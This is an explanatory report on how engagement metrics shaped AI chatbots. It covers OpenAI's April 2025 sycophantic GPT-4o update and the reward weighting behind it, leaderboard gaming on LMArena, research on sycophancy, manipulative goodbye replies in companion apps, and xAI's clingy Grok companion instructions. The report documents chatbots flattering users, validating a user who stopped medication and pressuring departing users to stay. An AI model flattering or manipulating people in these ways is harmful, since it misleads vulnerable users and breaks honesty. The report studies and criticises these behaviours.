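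Someone who comes back for help with a spreadsheet and someone who comes back because they have nobody else to talk to each count as one returning user. By April 2025 the rate of return had become an important measure for the team, and that month it released an update that flattered users. In October Turley, now head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition. His message to staff linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

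While product staff counted visits, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law requires, child exploitation material. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 the investigators were not yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company had some of the technology needed to do so. In its 2022 post, OpenAI mentioned classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that could detect content about self-harm. It used them to enforce its content policy and filter training data, which are different tasks from finding users in trouble.

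Privacy is a serious reason for restraint, since few people want a company to search their conversations for evidence of mental illness. But a company can use automated counts to estimate how common a problem is without identifying anybody. After August 2025, OpenAI's safety staff analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users and potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15 per cent, or about 560,000 and 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. The figures do not show that ChatGPT caused these problems, because any group that large includes many people with psychosis. OpenAI has since begun searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

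### What OpenAI's studies of users found

OpenAI's first study of users' emotional well-being grew out of a voice mode the company demonstrated in May 2024. The voice sighed, paused for breath and became so flirtatious during a live broadcast that staff cut the sound. Outside testers with early access told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when their work ended. That autumn, safety researchers at OpenAI joined a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study how such conversations affected people.

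MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes two studies. In one, OpenAI used automated classifiers to search nearly 40 million interactions for emotional cues, without any person reading them, and compared the results with survey answers from more than 4,000 users. The vast majority of conversations contained no such cues. Emotional use was concentrated in a small group of heavy voice users, who were more likely to agree that they considered ChatGPT a friend. The researchers warned that effects on such a small group could be missed in platform-wide averages.

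In the other study, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and asked them about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The engaging voice, which had prompted the research, led to no worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. Voice of either kind led to better well-being after brief use but worse well-being after prolonged daily use.

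Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, with less emotional dependence. Unexpectedly, non-personal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users, so it seems possible to become attached to a chatbot by frequently asking it for practical help.

On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes. The researchers had assigned the type of voice but not the amount of use, so they could not tell whether long sessions made people lonelier or lonely people stayed longer. The study also relied on self-reports from English-speaking American adults, and a month may be too short for some effects to appear.

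The link between heavy use and loneliness was awkward for a company that tracked use as a sign of success. If heavy use makes people lonelier, increasing use harms them. If loneliness leads to heavy use, some of the growth may come from unhappy people relying on ChatGPT more, and the product team cannot assume that it helps them.

*How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by OpenAI and a Harvard economist, examined what people do with the product. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the researchers classified 1.58 million messages drawn at random from more than 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and July 2025. Practical guidance made up 28.3 per cent of the messages, writing 28.1 per cent and requests for information 21.3 per cent.

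Work and personal use of ChatGPT were about equal in June 2024, but by July 2025 roughly 73 per cent of messages were unrelated to work. The number of work messages more than tripled in that time, while personal messages increased about eightfold.

The sample left out business accounts, people who had not logged in and users under 18. The study with MIT also excluded under-18s, so neither covers teenagers at school. People aged 18 to 25 sent 46 per cent of the messages in the later study, which counted messages rather than people and so gave more weight to those who write most. Its "practical guidance" category could include both a soup recipe and advice on whether to stop taking a medicine. The study is a good record of what adults ask ChatGPT for, but it can't show whether the answers helped them.

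### Do researchers state a purpose?

Like many machine learning researchers, those at OpenAI paid little attention to users. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane et al., 2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, published in 2008–09 and 2018–19. Only 15 per cent of the papers connected their project to a need in society, and 1 per cent discussed possible negative effects. The qualities they presented as good were mostly performance, generalisation, efficiency, novelty and building on earlier work.

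A paper on a faster way to train a model can be useful without naming anyone who will benefit. The study also ends before chatbots became consumer products. Still, it helps explain why Turley's colleagues found his question strange. Researchers in their field judged a result by whether it beat the previous one and left others to decide how to use it.

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people want. Jessica Dai's essay *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023) argues that in practice much of this work helps companies turn their models into products people will pay for, and that it leaves open what the models should be aligned to. OpenAI's account of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, partly supports her. Developers overwhelmingly preferred it to the original model, but OpenAI says it began as research on long-term alignment, without a commercial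 motive. OpenAI also acknowledged in 2022 that safety and usefulness to customers would not always coincide, and that what benefits a user may harm society.

*Who is AI For?*, by Irpan, who works in the field, argues that for now AI is for AI developers. Developers admire mathematics and science contests, he writes, so they test their models on them, though most people don't care about the results. They concentrate on code because it makes money and a computer can check it. He cites the historian Dan Cohen's count of the 3,000 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test for advanced AI, which found more than 1,200 on mathematics and 16 on history.

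Irpan's best example comes from OpenAI. When the company gave a few filmmakers early access to Sora, its video generator, the filmmakers found that it did not reliably follow terms such as "pan" and "tilt". One estimated that a request for a camera pan worked about six times out of ten. OpenAI's researchers had been thinking about generating images, and were surprised that anyone would ask for a particular camera movement. Irpan credits OpenAI for asking the filmmakers at all.

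Irpan's argument is more convincing about which skills developers choose to measure than about who benefits. Programmers in ordinary companies pay a great deal for help with code, and Irpan accepts that training on mathematics and code has improved reasoning in other areas. ChatGPT's users also found many uses for it that its developers had not chosen.

### What release can teach

OpenAI bases its defence on that last point. A language model can write a poem or explain a tax form, and its developers cannot list every use in advance. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that if AI progresses through a series of gradually more useful systems, the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from how people use the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." The company calls this policy iterative deployment and contrasts it with its 2019 decision to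 hold back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse.

OpenAI's records contain examples of such learning. Its staff worried that people would use GPT-3 to write long misleading articles, so they limited the length of its output. When they tried longer outputs with a few customers, they found that the limits had little effect on rule violations, and came to think that short posts might be the greater danger. The study with MIT also found that a flirtatious voice was not the main problem, though it had been reasonable to guess that it would be.

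The Replika record partly supports the argument. OpenAI's staff learned how attached people could become to a chatbot because another company had released one and its users wrote about their distress. A laboratory test probably could not have revealed this, since attachment takes weeks to form and requires a real person. But Krueger found the dangerous advice about eating disorders and suicide by typing questions into the model, which anyone at OpenAI could have done before any customer had access.

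A company also learns from a release only what it is prepared to look for and act on. By 2021 OpenAI had seen a chatbot, Replika, become a substitute for friends and therapists, and Krueger's tests had shown that OpenAI's own model could give dangerous advice. After releasing ChatGPT to the public, OpenAI counted visits from early 2023, but it did not begin its first study of emotional effects until 2024 or add searches for distress until 2025. The procedure that had brought Replika to the reviewers' attention applied to other companies' products, so it did not cover ChatGPT.

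In October 2025, Altman announced that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, reversing the policy that followed the Replika dispute. OpenAI planned to launch the feature in December, postponed it to early 2026 and shelved it indefinitely in March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes the problems, drawing on Financial Times reporting. Models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of illegal acts, which engineers struggled to filter out. The software that estimated users' ages was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. Advisers warned of unhealthy emotional attachments, and some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside."

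OpenAI learned all of this without releasing the feature to the public. The investors' objection also shows commercial pressure favouring caution, though it depended on the expected returns, and a feature with a large upside might have gone ahead despite the same warnings. In September 2026 the company again acted before release, when it decided not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

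OpenAI told the Financial Times that before releasing the erotic feature, it would do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments, a subject its staff had argued about in 2020. The feature still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

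## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 that flattered its users

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it because users were complaining publicly about how heavily it flattered them. OpenAI published two explanations within days, and journalists later interviewed the staff involved. These accounts show in unusual detail how engineers trained this fault into the model and how managers came to approve the update.

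### How OpenAI chose the update

Engineers at OpenAI usually test many small changes to training separately and then combine them into one model, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains. The April changes concerned user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests of these versions, users preferred the replies of one known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

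The last check was what staff called a "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and said it felt off. It did too much to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees told the reporters that the team created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. In OpenAI's vaguer account, some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, while others were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

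OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already ruled out flattery. Fortune quotes it: "The assistant exists to help the user, not flatter them". But OpenAI had not finished developing a test for sycophancy, while Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's standard evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly dealt with malicious users.

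Managers had to weigh a few colleagues' impressions against favourable numbers, and they chose the numbers. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

Users objected at once. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a more worrying reported case, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I’m proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

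On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began moving everyone back to a version from late March, known as GG. It told the public that GG had "more balanced" behaviour. GG flattered users less than the version it replaced, but it was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had called too sycophantic on X. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

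### How a new signal changes what training favours

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI already combined several signals, such as whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe. In a simple version of this method, engineers multiply each score by a weight and add up the results, so a new signal reduces the influence of the old ones.

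Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The model can give a candid answer or a flattering one, and the training software scores both.

| | Main signal | User ratings | Total with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Training makes candid answers more likely when user ratings have a small weight, but flattering answers more likely when user ratings and the main signal are weighted equally. Neither answer has changed, and the main signal still scores the candid one higher. If *w* is the weight on user ratings and 1 − *w* is the weight on the main signal, the two answers tie when 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*, which gives *w* = 0.375.

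Because of this threshold, changes that look harmless separately can be harmful together. Imagine that two teams each propose raising the weight on user ratings by 0.15, starting from 0.1. Either change alone brings the weight to 0.25, and the candid answer still wins by 0.70 to 0.60, so testing each change separately would reveal no problem. Both together bring the weight to 0.40, and the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.64.

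OpenAI similarly said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." The company also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not publish the weights. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries blamed user feedback more directly, saying that OpenAI had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

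The A/B test was a poor safeguard against flattery because it measured almost the same thing as the new signal. It counted thumbs up and down, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. If people tend to rate flattery too highly, a model trained on their ratings will learn to flatter, and will then score well on a test based on their ratings. The Model Behavior team's check was cruder, but its members judged the replies against OpenAI's rules for the model, so it didn't share that error.

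It's unclear why users in the test liked a model that the public ridiculed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. People may enjoy compliments at first but tire of them with repetition. It's also possible that most users kept liking HH and the complaints came from a vocal minority.

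### Why people prefer agreeable answers

Researchers had described the underlying problem well before the update. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues showed that a convincingly written sycophantic answer is preferred to a correct one in a meaningful share of comparisons. Training on such comparisons rewards a model for agreeing with users. Later experiments have looked at personal advice, where there's often no correct answer to check against.

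*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from several companies and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Some of the test questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that they were, the models still sided with them 51 per cent of the time.

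The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. Those who got the sycophantic AI were 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right and 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Participants often described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "honest". In another experiment, with imagined disputes, telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't make it less persuasive.

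These experiments had no neutral condition, so being criticised could explain part of the gap. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral condition and found smaller effects. For three weeks, participants talked about personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, while a control group used none. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. People with the sycophantic AI spent no less time with others, but they became nearly as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from friends and family.

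In another of their studies, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three AIs, unlabelled and in random order, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, whereas those who picked the challenging AI tended to say that it gave the most objective advice. A company that ran this study as a product test would conclude that it should release the sycophantic AI, but a large minority of its customers would prefer something else, which fits what happened in April.

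Training a model to be friendly can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o, on real conversations in which they had rewritten the AI's replies to sound warmer. The rewrites were meant to keep the same content. On questions about facts, medicine, conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Three of the models, when trained instead on cold, concise rewrites, made about as many errors as the originals or fewer, so the extra training itself was not the cause.

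Four of the five warm models scored as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, while the smallest scored lower on the knowledge test. A developer could therefore make a model worse at telling sad people the truth without noticing it in the usual scores, much as OpenAI's evaluations had looked good in April.

Some users want the affirmation. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana studied posts and comments on Reddit's ChatGPT forum from the second half of 2025. Many people found the praise irritating, but people coping with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought it out for support. Forum posts can't show how common either reaction is, but they suggest that some of the people who most value an agreeable chatbot could also be harmed by it.

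After the update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain why that is hard. A thumbs-up arrives immediately and applies to one reply. If someone leaves a job after a conversation about it and regrets it six months later, the company probably never finds out, and even if it did, it couldn't tell which reply was responsible. *Position* proposes that companies offer an optional mode, trained and tested for users' long-term well-being with follow-up measures such as regret and progress towards goals.

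### The same preference in public rankings

Companies also compete for users' approval in public. On LMArena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64 per cent of their contests. Journalists, AI companies and researchers follow the ranking, so a high place is valuable publicity.

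*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models. It found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 in one month before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. If 27 versions were equally good and chance shifted their measured scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

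The site also didn't guarantee that customers could use the version it ranked. Meta's high-ranking Llama 4 entry was an experimental version that the company had tuned for conversation, and it differed from the model Meta released.

Singh and colleagues also measured how much a company can gain by training on data from the site. When they raised the share of this data in their training mix from zero to 70 per cent, their model's win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained to its organisers, but their main figures come from data on the contests. The audit showed that companies can improve their rank by fitting a model to the voters without making it better in general, though it didn't measure flattery.

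At OpenAI, the leaderboard and the flattery were more closely connected. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a repost of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a training method known internally as LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and engineers trained GPT-4o on the users' choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this data were hardly better at science or reasoning. But when OpenAI entered one anonymously on LMArena, it did far better than expected, and GPT-4o went to the top of the ranking in May 2024.

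Daily use of ChatGPT rose as well. One person who worked on the model described the increase as "like a ‘wow’ bump" rather than a small, statistically significant one. Some staff warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates. If this account is right, OpenAI had already been training on users' preferences for a year when it added the thumbs-up signal in April 2025, which would help explain why GG was sycophantic too.

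### Lawsuits and estimates of distress

HH was in general use for only a few days, so it can't account for most of the harm attributed to ChatGPT. Altman and other OpenAI leaders were already getting puzzling emails in March from people who believed the chatbot understood them as no human had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died.

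Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and killed himself in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested he call a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued in August, and by November OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. Families accuse the company of putting engagement before safety.

Cases like these can't show how often ChatGPT causes a crisis, or how many of these people would have become ill anyway, and OpenAI says this is still an open question. Sycophancy is also only part of the problem. It is a likely cause when a chatbot agrees that a user has discovered a secret of physics, but Raine's case involved another failure, since OpenAI acknowledged after the lawsuit that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

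In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It was less validating and pushed back against delusional ideas. OpenAI said the new model gave over 25 per cent fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. Psychiatrists at Stanford who tested it with Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, also found it better at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

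Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed signs of psychosis, mania, emotional attachment or suicide risk, with some users in more than one group. It estimated that 0.15 per cent of users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week.

OpenAI warned that the estimates could change materially, because rare conditions are hard to count. Suppose that 50 of every 100,000 users are in crisis, and that a program detects 40 of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest, or about 100 people. The measured rate would be 0.14 per cent, nearly three times the true rate of 0.05 per cent. A stricter program would wrongly flag fewer people but miss more of those in crisis.

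The company also reported that its October update to GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's guidelines 92 per cent of the time on a set of difficult conversations about mental health, up from 27 per cent for the August version. That comparison probably exaggerates the progress, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly. Clinicians provided a fairer measure by comparing the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They found that the new model gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable responses, depending on the subject. Pairs of clinicians agreed with each other in 71 to 77 per cent of cases.

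### Complaints about coldness and the "Code Orange" memo

Many users disliked the safer model, GPT-5. They found it cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Altman soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people, and some of them protested.

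OpenAI ranks urgent work by colour. In spring 2025 it declared a "code orange" over sycophancy and assigned more staff to the problem. In October Turley declared another "Code Orange", this time over growth, and the memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users. He told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users.

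The memo doesn't show that OpenAI planned to bring back flattery. A company can win users with faster replies or better search, and the complaints about coldness were real. But Turley had named the safer model's manner as a reason for weak growth, and making the model more agreeable had worked before. By the end of November, OpenAI also let customers choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly".

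In December, after Google's latest model overtook OpenAI's on LMArena, Altman declared a "code red". Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that he told staff in a memo to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of this data and could now benefit from using it. A spokeswoman said OpenAI balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, and the company said it had adjusted its training so that the feedback couldn't have too much influence.

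### How researchers test for sycophancy in 2026

OpenAI said after the April update that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and in October it added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models. Researchers define sycophancy in at least two ways. To test for substantive sycophancy, they ask a model the same question with different opinions attached, or argue with its answer, and see whether its judgment changes. To test for social sycophancy, they look at how the model treats the user, such as whether it offers validation, avoids being direct or accepts the user's version of events.

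In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) found that common measures of social sycophancy can count courtesy as sycophancy. They had a language model rewrite Reddit comments that told people they were in the wrong, so that the comments acknowledged the other person's point of view. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9 per cent of cases, yet the rewrites scored much higher for sycophancy. When 200 people compared originals and rewrites, they rated the courteous versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. The difference was only 0.13 points for model-written replies.

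Training a model to do well on these measures could make it curt without making it more honest, and users would have good reason to call it cold. This criticism applies less to Cheng and colleagues' finding about the 11 models, because they measured whether a model endorsed the user's actions, not how polite it was. Isley and colleagues also found that models could be more courteous without giving in to the user if they first committed to their own judgment. This suggests that developers can avoid at least some of the loss of accuracy that warmth caused in the Oxford experiments.

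### Commercial pressure or a missing test?

OpenAI attributes the April launch to a gap in its testing, and much of the evidence supports this explanation. The company's rules prohibited flattery, its staff were already building a test for it, and it withdrew HH within days even though people had returned more often when using that version. A model can also become sycophantic without a retention target. Cheng and colleagues found the same behaviour in models that anyone can download, whose makers earn nothing when someone running a private copy returns to it. Any developer that trains on people's preferences, even a charity, could make this mistake.

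But a blind spot doesn't explain why managers went ahead after the Model Behavior team had pointed to the problem. They could have delayed the launch until the sycophancy test was ready. The reports mention no deadline that would have made a delay difficult, and the version already in use was working. OpenAI says it launched because of positive signals from users, and by then the rate at which users returned was one of the product team's main measures of success.

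Commercial priorities also help explain why the test was missing. Since early 2023, OpenAI had paid a firm to track how often people used ChatGPT, but two years later it had no finished test for flattery, a fault that its own rules named and that a smaller competitor could already measure. The most likely explanation combines the missing test with these commercial priorities. Nobody could measure the flattery without a test, and OpenAI judged its product by usage, so it overruled objections that had no numbers behind them.

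OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good. A safer model that clearly lost users would test that promise, but the published record contains no such case. When OpenAI later introduced safety summaries, which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise dangers that become clear only over time, it checked whether they made everyday conversations less appealing. It reported "no meaningful user preference" either way, so it didn't have to choose between safety and appeal.

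## Companion chatbots built to prolong conversations

Companion chatbots sell an emotional bond, whereas OpenAI's rules forbade ChatGPT to flatter its users, and the company withdrew the update that made it do so. Apps such as Character.ai, Chai and Replika offer a character that acts as a friend, romantic partner or confidant. Replika users' attachment worried OpenAI's staff in 2020. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that Chai and Replika have millions of active users. In an earlier study, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School found that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion.

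### Why the moment of leaving matters

Companion apps sell subscriptions and extras, and some also show ads, and can show more of them in a longer conversation. The apps tend to lose many of their users over time, which is expensive for a business that relies on renewals.

Suppose an app charges $10 a month and a fifth of its subscribers leave each month. The average subscriber stays for 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 months and pays $50. If a tenth leave each month instead, the average subscriber stays for 10 months and pays $100, so halving the departure rate doubles the income from each subscriber. As with other subscriptions, time spent and return visits are the early signs of who will stay.

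People also tell companion chatbots when they are about to leave. De Freitas and two colleagues searched records from three chatbots and found that users said goodbye in about 12 per cent of conversations on two of them and 23 per cent on the third. The share could exceed half in long conversations. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that an app that earns money from engagement is "tempted to leverage" this moment to keep the user from leaving.

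### What six apps replied to a goodbye

To find out how often apps do this, the researchers tested six of the most popular companion apps on Google's app store. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then sending a scripted goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all, and sorted the manipulative ones into six types.

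Five of the apps gave manipulative replies to the departing user, 37 per cent of the time on average. Another version of the paper puts the share at 43 per cent. The rates were 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, gave no manipulative replies, and including it lowers the average from 37 to 31 per cent.

Flourish, a wellness app that belongs to a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion app can let users end a conversation without pressing them to stay. It had no advertisements or paid extras at the time, but one app isn't enough evidence that its source of revenue was the reason. Chai had both advertisements and paid extras, yet it manipulated users less often than Replika, which had no advertisements.

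The audit also couldn't establish why the apps replied as they did. A developer may have instructed them to be clingy, or training may have favoured clinginess without anyone intending it. On Character.ai, users create the characters, and the researchers picked popular ones. A possessive character may be popular because people talk to it for a long time, in which case the company benefits even though it didn't write the character.

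### Why people stayed, and which replies put them off

The researchers then ran experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In one, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then chose a goodbye from a list. Jessie replied with either a neutral message or one of five manipulative ones from the audit, and people could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In the final experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange with an imaginary companion app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

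| Type of reply | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to quit the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
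| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on talking | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some replies used more than one tactic. In the final experiment, the neutral reply was "Okay. That's all for now".

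Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer. The promise of "one more thing" worked best and produced the study's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement after a goodbye. The multiple is so large partly because hardly anyone wrote again after a neutral reply. In absolute terms, people sent about three more messages and stayed about 80 seconds longer. The researchers also paid the participants and told them to say goodbye, so they had less reason to leave than someone who needed to go.

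Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, but enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. After the other replies, anger led people to write more but not to stay longer, which suggests that they were telling the chatbot off. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that 75 per cent of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, including one whom the chatbot had "grabbed" and who offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

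The tactic does not depend on a long relationship: in another experiment, "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a later summary of the research, reports that people who perceived an intention to manipulate them were less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity.

In the final experiment, restraint, emotional neglect and pressure to respond all made people more inclined to quit the app and to complain about it to others. On a 100-point scale, their readiness to complain was 67 after restraint, compared with 35 after a neutral reply. A company that judged these replies only by messages sent would keep all of them, but if it also tracked cancellations, it would have reason to drop these three.

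But the "one more thing" tactic, which prolonged conversations the most, had no measurable effect on people's intention to quit or complain. Customers can punish a company only for manipulation they notice and resent. De Freitas advised companies to reconsider these tactics or "consider maybe only using some of them rather than others". The experiment measured what people said they would do after one message from an imaginary app, so real customers might still tire of the subtler tactics if they encountered them every night.

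### xAI's instructions and its reported metric

For one company, xAI, there is direct evidence of who wrote the clingy lines. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in 2023, and his rocket company SpaceX has since bought it. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, relies on documents for some parts of the story and interviews for others.

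The Post obtained and verified source code from Grok's website with instructions for Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion that xAI released in 2025. The code instructed Ani to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Instructions for another companion called for a connection that would leave users "wanting more right now", and a third set included the line "if the convo stalls, toss in a fun question". The Post also obtained a waiver in which xAI asked staff to pledge to work with sexual and other disturbing material. These documents show that xAI designed its companions to hold people's attention, but don't mention a metric.

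The evidence for the metric comes from two unnamed people, who said that in meeting after meeting Musk championed "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend conversing with Grok. A quick, useful answer that brings someone back the next day at least raises OpenAI's count of returning users. If xAI relied on user active seconds alone, the same answer would count against the product, because the user leaves sooner. The testimony is consistent with the documents, since one would expect a team with this target to write an instruction to revive a stalled conversation.

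Other claims also depend on unnamed sources. Three told Siddiqui and colleagues that xAI had originally advised staff to skip sexual material when labelling data, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. Two said this had changed by the summer of 2025. According to two, the team responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, had two or three members for most of that year, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Two also said that safety staff at X, Musk's social network, repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities.

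Musk, xAI and X did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment.

### The image scandal of January 2026

In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X. Users could tag Grok under a photograph of a real woman and tell it to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The total averages about 11,000 images an hour. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) cites a lower Bloomberg figure of nearly 6,700 an hour.

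X's filters were poorly suited to the problem because they typically caught child abuse images by matching them against a database of known ones, which doesn't include newly generated images. Two people said that X's safety staff also struggled to work out whom to contact at xAI.

Musk responded publicly that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", that Grok would refuse to make anything illegal, and that xAI would immediately fix any bug that "adversarial hacking" exposed.

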